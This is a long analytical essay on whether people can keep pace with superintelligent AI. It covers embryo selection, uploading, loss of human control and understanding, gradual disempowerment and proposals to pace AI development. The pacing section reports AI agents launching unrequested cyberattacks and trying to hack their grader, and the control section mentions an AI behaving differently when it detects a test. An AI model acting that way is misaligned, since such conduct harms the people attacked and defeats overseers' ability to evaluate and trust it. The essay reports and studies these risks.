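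### What firms and critics say now

The American company Nucleus Genomics released new prediction models in September 2026. Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics* quotes the company's founder, Kian Sadeghi: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." The company advertised a difference of about 14 IQ points. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, this is the expected gap (14.3 points) between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who choose the highest-scoring embryo instead of picking at random should expect to gain half of that, about 7.2 points. By the formula above, a gain of that size requires an accuracy of 0.62.

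Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and found that it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. Testing on siblings is important because a score can pick up family circumstances as well as genes. A variant that is common in prosperous families will seem to raise IQ even if it has no effect. Siblings grow up in the same circumstances, so comparing them removes this false signal. In an article from UC Davis, the historian Emily Merchant says the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

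A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the ceiling for IQ at about 14% within families, and the accuracy of scores from 2022 at 4.9%. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, allowed more than 33%. Karavani and colleagues' model turns all these percentages into approximate gains:

| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from ten embryos |
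|---|---|---|
| Scores of 2022 | 4.9% | 3.6 points |
| The critic's ceiling | 14% | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 7.1 points |
| The older ceiling | 33% | 9.4 points |

The dispute is therefore over a few points. Nucleus's figure is above the critic's ceiling, so either the ceiling is too low, Nucleus measured intelligence differently, or its figure is too high.

The National Advertising Division, which regulates American advertising on the industry's behalf, concluded in September that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening at all. Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, disagrees and argues in *Building Better Scores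 For Embryo Screening* that its own tests on siblings show the technology is ready. But most of the evidence comes from models, as the 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* points out, and nobody has yet followed selected children to adulthood.

Even if Nucleus is right, a gain of seven points would not produce a new kind of mind. If every child gained that much and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. The world would have more scientists of the highest ability, but most would be no more capable than the best scientists alive today.

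### Iterated selection and editing

A much larger change would need many rounds of selection. The article *Iterated embryo selection* suggests that these could raise a trait by several standard deviations within a fraction of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom describe the procedure:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which would mature within six months.
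3. Cross the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

At 3.5 points a round, ten rounds would add 35 points in about five years. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation that selection works on. The score would also become less reliable as the embryos diverged from the people whose DNA researchers used to build it. Avoiding inbreeding would take many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

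The main obstacle is the second step, since nobody has yet made working human sperm or eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2036 for the first birth from sperm or eggs made this way.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Scientists have already used the editing tool CRISPR to alter a single gene in embryos that became children. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which change expected IQ by a small fraction of a point. An editor would need to make hundreds of changes without a serious mistake, and CRISPR sometimes damages or destroys whole chromosomes. The editor would also need to know which variants affect intelligence, because editing the others wouldn't help. A polygenic score can predict intelligence without this knowledge, because it can use a variant that has no effect itself but that people usually inherit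 along with one that does.

### Objections to choosing children's genes

The most common objection is inequality. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* gives the price of Nucleus's original service as $5,999, on top of the cost of IVF. Defenders can reply that rich parents already buy private schools and tutors, and that governments could pay for selection as some do for IVF. But a genetic advantage, unlike tutoring, can be inherited and build up over generations. Public funding also wouldn't help people whose ancestry makes the scores inaccurate. Because the scores are so weak, Merchant worries less about a genetic divide than about how screening might reshape social institutions.

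Other critics worry about what selection does to family life. One concern, raised in Prospect, is that it may turn babies into products. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that the firms press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues instead that parents ought to select the best children they can. Greater intelligence might benefit people whatever their rank, since a population with more able scientists might cure more diseases. If intelligence only helped people win places at good universities, the critics would have the better argument, because a gain for everybody would leave everybody's rank unchanged.

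Selection and editing also differ in whom they could harm. A child born after selection would not have existed if the parents had chosen another embryo, so it is hard to say that the choice made that child worse off. Editing alters an embryo that might have become a healthy child anyway, so if the edit goes wrong, that child could have a serious complaint.

Many people seem willing to use embryo selection. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 1,467 Americans in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When participants had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

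### Enhancing people before superintelligence

Some researchers have hoped that more intelligent people would handle the arrival of superintelligence better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, set out the case in *New Paper* (2013). It suggested that, apart from brain emulation, iterated selection might be the only way to amplify intelligence that could greatly change the odds of getting safe AI before unsafe AI. A smarter humanity might also be wiser. But MIRI was unsure whether the effect would be good, because enhanced people might also build AI sooner. It thought a large workforce could divide up the work of making AI powerful more easily than the work of making it safe, so extra talent might speed up progress on power more than on safety.

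Timing is a more serious problem. Selection does nothing for anyone already born, and a child whose parents choose an embryo in early 2027 will not turn 20 until late 2047. Few people do important research at that age. With iterated selection, the first children would reach 20 in the early 2060s if the forecast of 2036 is right and ten rounds take five years. Meanwhile, AI improves every year. In 2005, about as long ago as the child chosen in 2027 would take to reach 20, amateurs with ordinary computers were still beating the strongest chess machines.

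The plan therefore makes sense only if governments or companies slow AI down by decades. Someone who expects such a delay can reasonably want to use it to raise a more capable generation. Without it, enhanced children would grow up in a world that AI had already transformed, and they would have had no part in deciding how.

This objection doesn't rule out enhancement eventually closing the capability gap. The glass-ceiling worry is about a permanent limit, and an enhanced generation might understand in 2070 what nobody could understand in 2040. A superintelligence might also develop safer and stronger enhancement methods than people have. But even a greatly enhanced brain would have the physical limits of living tissue, while the machines kept improving.

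### How uploading would work

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several ways for people to leave the biological brain behind, as he thinks they would probably have to do to match machines. One is to build a working model of a particular person's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work involved, which falls into four steps:

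1. **Scanning.** Researchers record the activity of neurons in the living brain. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Reconstructing.** Software lines up the images, traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons connect. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
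3. **Modelling.** Each neuron becomes a set of equations. In a simple version, incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, which leaks away between them, and the neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. Researchers adjust the equations until the model reproduces the recorded activity.
4. **Running.** A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons together and connects them to a real or simulated body. Researchers then compare its behaviour with the original's.

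Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside the brain, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Even writings, videos and medical scans together contain far less information than a brain, so many different minds could have produced the same records. This casts doubt on Chalmers's suggestion that a superintelligence might use such records to rebuild dead people.

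### How far researchers have got

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The position in 2025 was roughly this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All | About half |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, correction under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
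| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, during medical care |

People had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. Models based on the fly's connectome have correctly predicted how some of its circuits control feeding and grooming. Computers have also run models with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were simplified and their wiring wasn't copied from a real person's brain.

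Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At that price, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion to map. For a mouse brain, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing, though AI has since removed much of the need for correction. Mapping a human brain would also produce more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of images.

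A harder problem is that a wiring diagram doesn't specify how the brain works. Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet but little about the chemistry that determines how strongly one affects the other. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but their models still reproduce only some of its behaviour. Recording every neuron's activity would help, but no one has managed this for any animal, and it may be physically impossible in a living human brain. Researchers would have to work out how structure determines activity in small animals, then apply those rules to people. They also don't know which details they can leave out. A model that left out how synapses change with experience might talk like the original person for a minute but could not learn anything.

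The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons may be possible within the decade. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, says human emulation will happen, probably in a few decades. Chalmers doubted that it would take only decades and allowed up to three centuries. On any of these estimates, AI is likely to surpass people first, and may then do most of the remaining work on uploading.

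### Whether an upload would be conscious

According to some theories, only living tissue can have experiences. Chalmers favours functionalist theories, in which consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He accepts that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons could be either.

To support functionalism, Chalmers imagines tiny devices that replace a brain's neurons one at a time. Each device responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did, so the person goes on talking and acting as before. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have to end it, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, the person might at some stage see only in black and white but sincerely insist that the world was as colourful as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because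 a conscious person would be completely out of touch with their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

Chalmers's argument assumes that a device can copy everything a neuron does, which nobody has shown. As with Schneider's chip test, the person's insistence that nothing has changed proves little. Chalmers relies instead on the claim that it would be odd for anyone to be so wrong about their own mind. But some patients blinded by brain damage deny that they are blind. His supporters can answer that the damage has impaired these patients' judgement, whereas the brain in his example works normally. On balance, the argument gives good reason to expect a perfect copy to be conscious, but weaker reason to expect it of a copy that leaves out some of the brain's workings, as early copies surely would.

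### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts running a digital copy, DigiDave. The man who walks out of the laboratory is still Dave, so DigiDave seems to be a different person with the same memories. It is hard to see how killing Dave could turn DigiDave into him. If it couldn't, people die when uploading destroys their brains.

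Chalmers contrasts this case with one in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. No single operation seems enough to kill him, so the fully uploaded Dave should still be Dave. The surgeons could do the same over hours, or even minutes, and it isn't clear why doing it instantly would be different.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one contains a mistake. An optimist can say that Dave survives twice in the first case, once in each body. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages are essential, just as a ship remains the same ship if sailors replace its planks one by one but not if they build a copy. A pessimist could also hold that Dave dies gradually, but then ordinary changes in the brain might be slowly killing everyone.

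In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 931 philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. Of these, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and 31% that they would die. Chalmers would accept gradual uploading but hesitate before the destructive kind. Current research could lead to the destructive kind, because the scans that show synapses require a dead brain cut into slices. Nobody knows how to build the devices that gradual uploading needs.

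### Improving an upload until it matches a superintelligence

A newly uploaded mind would still have human limits. Engineers might begin by running it faster. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could learn up to about 260 gigabytes a year, compared with 26 megabytes for a person. If AI produced a terabyte of important results a year, the upload would need explanations only about four times shorter than the originals to keep up. This would solve much of the time problem without changing anyone's character. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that running even a mouse-sized brain in real time strains present computers, so such speeds are a distant prospect. The advantage would also disappear after about 13 years if the AI's output doubled every year.

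Running an upload faster would not increase the three or four items that its working memory holds. If a quality superintelligence can have thoughts that people can't, the upload would need a different design to have them too. Chalmers argues that a person could survive even a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time and the person at each stage remembered and resembled the one before. Growing up is similar. A physicist shares few thoughts with the four-year-old she once was, but we still say she is the same person.

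A four-year-old can grow up to be a physicist who understands relativity, even though the child never understood it. In the same way, an uploaded person who became superintelligent could take part in later science, and for that person the glass ceiling would have been temporary. Whether they would still be human is partly a choice of words, and it matters less than whether they would still care about the things that had made them want to take part. An engineer who improved the upload's reasoning might also have to change its interests and feelings, and a series of small changes, each acceptable to the person at the time, could end with someone the original would not have wanted to become. If only a name and some old memories were left of the original, the redesign would be hard to distinguish from switching on an AI and giving it those memories.

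Even if uploading succeeded, people who declined it would face the same gap as before, and some former humans would now be on the other side. Those uploads might make good interpreters at first, since they would remember how it feels to be confused by a proof, but they would lose this advantage as they changed.

Declining to upload would be reasonable, because someone who uploaded and was wrong about consciousness or identity would have died. Chalmers expects most doubts to disappear once people have uploaded friends who seem unchanged, but an unconscious copy would seem unchanged too. He describes the alternative to uploading as life in "an increasingly slow biological embodiment". The body would be no slower than it is now, but if jobs and research sped up to match the uploads, many people might feel they had to upload too.

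## What would follow if people could not keep up

Some people will decline to upload or enhance themselves, and the technology may never arrive. If AI keeps pulling ahead, people who do neither could lose control over what happens to them. Their work, especially in science, could also lose its worth once machines do it better.

Either loss can happen without the other. A kind and reliable AI might look after everybody's interests but leave scientists with nothing to discover. Or people might keep enjoying science as a pastime while systems they couldn't influence decided how they lived. The first would hardly trouble someone who doesn't care about science, but the second would trouble almost anyone.

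### Controlling what nobody understands

The argument from control is that people who don't understand an AI's work can't really control it, because control includes being able to direct the work, correct it and consent to it, and all three require understanding. To direct the work, people have to know which option serves their aims. To correct it, they have to notice a mistake while they can still fix it. To consent to it, they have to know what they are agreeing to.

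Suppose an AI writes new banking rules with 40,000 clauses that no person can understand. Ministers comparing drafts can't tell which one protects savers best. If several banks fail, officials can't tell whether the rules caused the failures or prevented worse ones. Voters who approve the rules know only that an AI recommended them.

The argument is too strong if it requires people to understand how everything works, since a patient can choose a treatment by its effects alone. People do need to understand the consequences and what failure would look like. The argument therefore applies mainly when nobody can describe the consequences in familiar terms or when the harm appears too late to undo, and both are true of the banking rules.

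Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that this kind of dependence has begun without superintelligence. Institutions are starting to take advice from AI on matters such as military logistics and financial risk, while the supply of people who could examine that advice is shrinking. Park illustrates what those people contribute with a small neural network that researchers trained to add numbers on a circular scale, much as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. When they examined its inner workings, they found that it had turned addition into rotation, a method nobody had taught it. On a 12-hour clock, adding 5 would mean turning through five-twelfths of a circle. The researchers recognised the method only because they already knew the mathematics of rotations and waves.

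Park's evidence that such people are becoming scarcer comes from American universities. In 2026 George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. These cuts followed a year of turmoil in federal funding, so they don't show that AI is driving people out of the subject. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes how AI could do so. If an AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a laboratory that wants results will buy computing time and hire fewer students. Its output rises at first, but a generation later there are too few experienced scientists to notice when the AI has gone wrong.

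Park wants institutions to require AI systems to state the claims behind an important decision in a form a computer can check. An AI that designed a bridge, for example, could prove that no beam would carry more than its safe load. Park accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. If the AI underestimated the traffic, its proof would not show that the bridge is safe. But people would have to examine only the premises, which may be much shorter than the reasoning.

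Park also argues that formal checking needs many trained mathematicians, because early attempts to put the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture into Lean either failed or assumed deep theorems without proving them. That evidence was soon out of date, since by November an AI had written a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that needed no unproved assumptions. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they want. This is far harder for a policy than for a theorem, because nobody has a definition of a fair banking system as precise as the agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

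### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control because nobody needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI seizing power. People influence governments, markets and culture through explicit choices, such as voting and buying things, and also because these systems can't run without them. A government can't ignore all its people for long, because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can block an order if enough of them refuse it.

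If AI replaced human work, people would lose the influence they have because governments need their labor and taxes. A government could raise its money from AI companies and enforce its laws with machines. Elections might continue, but rulers would have less to fear from ignoring the results. Oil states are a rough precedent, since many have answered less to their citizens than states that depend on taxing them. Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil, shows that this isn't inevitable.

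Losses of human influence in one area could then speed up losses in another. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits lobbying for laws that favoured more automation, and AI-made news and entertainment could persuade people to accept the change. Each step might look like an improvement at the time, because the AI accountant or civil servant would do the job better. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent, and that people might end up unable to secure even their basic needs.

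A lack of understanding would make this process harder to stop. Laws and markets could become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI help. People already need lawyers to understand many laws, but lawyers are citizens who live under those laws too. If only an AI could explain someone's rights, and only another AI could check the explanation, the person might not notice that those rights were shrinking.

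Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the resistance that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes and new laws. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. How people react to AI depends on what they believe about it as well as what it does, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

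Events in 2026 support the objection. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, and members of Congress proposed several strong laws. But people were resisting while almost every institution still depended on human work, and that dependence gives resistance much of its force. A strike achieves little if the employer can quickly replace the strikers with AI. So the objection gives reason to think that people may well prevent disempowerment if they act early, but less reason to think they could do so later. Jedlička does not expect a smooth outcome either, since fear of what AI will bring could itself cause serious conflict before the most powerful systems exist.

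### The comparison with human experts

A common reply to the control argument is that people already depend on experts they can't check. Few airline passengers could tell whether an engineer had designed the wing correctly, but most fly without worrying.

Passengers can rely on a plane's wings without understanding them because other people understand them. Engineers at rival companies, regulators and accident investigators can examine the design and testify if they find a fault. If an AI system were beyond every human expert, nobody could do this. A passenger's daughter can also study engineering and come to understand wings herself. Learning how an AI system works would be impossible if human minds could not grasp the subject, and impractical if it took 300 years to learn.

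Experts also share most of their clients' basic interests. A pilot is on the same plane as the passengers, and a doctor who gives bad advice can lose their career and has to live in the same town as their patients. These pressures don't always make experts honest, but an AI might not be under any of them. Second opinions from copies of one model are also less useful, because the copies are more likely to make the same mistake than two doctors from different medical schools.

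The comparison still holds in a wide range of cases. When an AI's work is difficult but some people can follow it, everyone else can rely on those people as they do now. The comparison gradually fails as fewer people can follow the work and those who can need longer to do it.

Another reply is that people can judge an AI by its results. Jeannot notes that chess players trust a program's moves because it wins, even when they can't explain them. But a chess program can play thousands of games in a day, each with a clear result. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one decision in 1,000, people would need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without such a mistake, assuming the decisions are independent. A hospital could collect that many X-ray readings in weeks, but an AI that drew up one national budget a year would take 3,000 years.

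A good record is also weak evidence if the AI behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the next decision is unlike the earlier ones, as decisions about new technology often are. Jeannot adds that people who understand a theory can often tell where it will stop working. People who have only a record of its successes may not find out until it fails.

The most promising reply is that trustworthy AI could help people oversee other AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects well-made systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. An AI critic could find the clause in the banking rules that puts savers at risk and explain it in a paragraph. Interactive proofs show that even a weak checker can catch false claims from a far stronger system on some precise questions.

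But people then need a reason to trust the critic. They might start with an AI simple enough for them to test thoroughly, use it to examine a slightly stronger one, and continue upwards. Errors could build up, however. If each step has a 95% chance of catching whatever is wrong with the next system, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten steps in a ten-step chain work is only about 60%. Checking each system in several unrelated ways would improve the odds. This approach could let people control systems well beyond their own understanding, but nobody has yet shown how far it can go.

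### What human work would be worth

In 2000 the journal *Nature* published a very short story by Ted Chiang, later reprinted as "The Evolution of Human Science". It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anybody last submitted original research. "Metahumans", whose parents had them enhanced as embryos, are now far ahead of human scientists. They share their findings directly between brains in a form that other people can't read. Human scientists are left to interpret translations of metahuman papers, take apart metahuman devices and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

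The human scientists in the story live in an age of plenty and nobody oppresses them, but they have lost their place in discovery. Critics in the story compare them to Native Americans studying how to smelt bronze when they could buy European steel. The editorial argues that the comparison would fit better if humans had to compete with metahumans, and that understanding metahuman work might one day help ordinary people enhance themselves. It ends with the point that the humans who invented the original technology were no smarter than the editorial's readers.

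Parts of Chiang's story no longer seem far-fetched. Mathematicians who write guides to the 17-million-line Riemann proof are interpreting a text they didn't produce and can't read in full. Unlike the scientists in the story, they can get help from AI, which wrote the proof and has also written much of the explanation.

David Chalmers expects human lives to lose some of their significance if people live as inferiors beside superhuman systems, even kind ones. Ordinary life gives some reason to doubt this, since nearly everybody is worse at physics than the best physicists and few people think this makes their lives less significant. But people can take pride in physics as a human achievement, and they can be the best in their own circle at something else, such as teaching or cooking. A system that was better at everything would take away both consolations unless people came to see its achievements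 as partly theirs.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar's arguments about human enhancement offer a different kind of comfort. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he opposes "radical" enhancement, which would take human abilities far beyond their present limits. He argues that people value an achievement partly because they can imagine themselves doing it. Someone who jogs can watch a champion run a marathon in just over two hours and have some idea of what it takes. The jogger would find it harder to care about the performance of a being that covered the distance in five minutes. If science is like this, human scientists have less reason to envy superhuman science, because it is not simply a better version of the activity they love.

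This explains why a car that outruns every sprinter doesn't spoil the Olympics. It is less convincing for science, because scientists also want to know the answer. Someone who has spent 20 years trying to find out what dark matter is wants the truth, even if it is hard for a human mind to grasp. An AI that found it would have done what that person was trying to do.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a world where technology can do everything better than people. He describes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, they no longer have to work for a living but can fill their time with sport, learning and raising children. In deep redundancy, even those activities lose their practical point. People don't need to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains.

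Bostrom thinks much would still be left. Life could be intensely enjoyable, and people could be absorbed in activities they value for their own sake. They could also give themselves purpose by setting goals that only their own effort can meet. Someone who resolves to climb a mountain on foot can't meet that goal by taking a helicopter. Other people can give them such goals too. If a grandmother wants a letter that her grandson wrote himself, a letter from an AI would not meet her wish, even if it were better written.

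Chess is the best-known example of a human pursuit that has survived superhuman machines. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, decades after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Many of those accounts are inactive, but the game is clearly thriving. People enjoy playing opponents of their own strength, spectators care about the players, and the rules forbid help from a computer.

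People play chess for its own sake, however, whereas they did arithmetic because they needed the results. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and engineering firms employed people called "computers" to do calculations. Machines ended that profession, and hardly anybody took up arithmetic for pleasure. Research resembles both chess and arithmetic. Many mathematicians would carry on for pleasure, as chess players do. A medical researcher who entered the field to cure a disease would probably be glad that an AI had cured it, but would need another reason to continue.

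### Discovering what a machine already knows

Some of the value of discovery remains even when a machine already has the answer. A person who then works it out independently isn't the first to know it and gives other people nothing new to use. But the work takes the same skill and brings the same understanding as it would have if they had been first.

In 1822, Jean-François Champollion deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs, which every Egyptian scribe had once known how to read. People still count this as one of the great discoveries because nobody alive at the time could read the script. Explaining an AI's result that no person understood would be a similar achievement, since it would bring the idea into human knowledge for the first time.

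If the AI can explain the answer to anyone who asks, the researcher becomes more like a student working through a problem with the solution at the back of the book. That is worth doing, and people do crosswords even though the answers are available, but a crossword takes an evening. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, and few people would spend that long on a question they could settle in an afternoon by asking an AI.

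In mathematics, too, the answer can be the least valuable part of a discovery. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that almost nobody had thought the Riemann hypothesis was false. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion cases, and mathematicians had spent a century working out what would follow if it were true. Pagel finds much of the excitement in the new connections between branches of mathematics that the proof probably contains but nobody has found yet. People who found them would be making discoveries, at least until an AI did that work too.

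People's chances to be the first to solve a problem are already becoming rare. Pagel used a Wikipedia list and Claude's help to count the famous mathematical problems solved each year. He found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, with no known use of AI, and 13 for 2026, all solved with AI. The list is informal, but the change is too large for that to matter much.

If research comes to feel pointless, fewer people will spend a decade learning to do it, and fewer will be able to inspect what AI produces. People could then lose control of AI. To prevent this, universities might have to pay people to understand existing results, even if that understanding may never be needed.

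### Slowing AI down

Another response is to slow the gap's growth. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define "pacing" as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts this with a pause, which stops progress. Under pacing, governments or companies would set the speed of progress and could raise it when they were confident that institutions could cope.

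In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it making AI safe. He would first have outside inspectors work inside AI companies, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

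Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for laws that include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic, Amodei's company, has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would gain if the law also slowed its rivals, though that doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

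The SAFE AI Act would let the American government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released it as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, and it is not law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would allow CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, to make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the resources used to develop a model, such as computing power, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let it ban AI research that runs without people.

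The draft's prospects are uncertain. Maloy is its only Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider very long at the current rate of progress. The growth limits have also had little publicity. When the sponsors published an outline in November, the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promoted safety plans, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention limits on growth (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

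California's SB 27, which a state senator introduced in December, is more specific. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would apply from April 2027 to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. The first would cap the share of its computing power that each company could use for that work. The second would bar a company from using a model to automate AI research for a set period after last changing it, though the company could still test the model and sell access to it. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

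### How slow would be slow enough

These proposals aim to give people time to make AI safe. Slowing AI enough for people to understand its discoveries would be much more demanding. Suppose AI at first produces as many important results in a field each year as people can learn in that time, and people have to learn them in order. The table shows when people would finish learning the results from years 10 and 30.

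| AI's output doubles every | People finish the results of year 10 in | People finish the results of year 30 in |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Year 1,023 | About year 1.1 billion |
| 3 years | Year 35 | About year 3,900 |
| 10 years | Year 14 | Year 98 |

Slower growth makes a big difference, but people still fall further behind as long as output grows and their learning doesn't. To prevent that, governments would have to stop the growth or use the time gained to improve explanations and teaching as fast as output grows.

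A limit on capability might not limit output. A company could obey the SAFE AI Act's bounds and still produce about ten times as many results by running ten times as many copies of the same model. Regulators would also struggle to measure capability. Two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, although one did 17 points better on Epoch's own work. Leicht complains that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, so politicians may adopt a flawed version in a hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too harshly.

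Delay could also lead to more deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If faster medical progress could save a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. Someone who thinks AI might kill everybody could still accept that delay, because lowering the chance of eight billion deaths by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives on average. But that defence works only for delay that makes AI safer. It would be much harder to justify to patients a delay meant to give scientists time to understand a cure.

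A slowdown could be lighter in medicine than in AI research. SB 27's delay works roughly this way, since customers could use a new model while its maker still had to wait before using it to build the next one. This would keep more of the benefits but do little to help people follow the results.

### Rivals who do not slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. This may be why Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. An agreement between companies would solve the problem within one country, but Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

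The problem is harder between countries, because no authority can impose the same limit on all of them. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Leicht thinks that a country that paused and later resumed could end up worse off than when it stopped. Any treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors might find a very large data centre, but a government could more easily hide better software or lie about what its computers were doing.

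Lifland and colleagues reply that limits in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and can steal American methods, so less advanced American systems would leave them less to copy. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would weaken as China caught up and vanish if it took the lead. Domestic limits could therefore allow some time to negotiate a treaty, but they couldn't replace one for long.

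A country that slowed down alone would not preserve people's understanding of science either. If a rival's AI went on making discoveries, scientists in the slower country could ignore them or try to interpret them from outside, as the human scientists do in Chiang's story.
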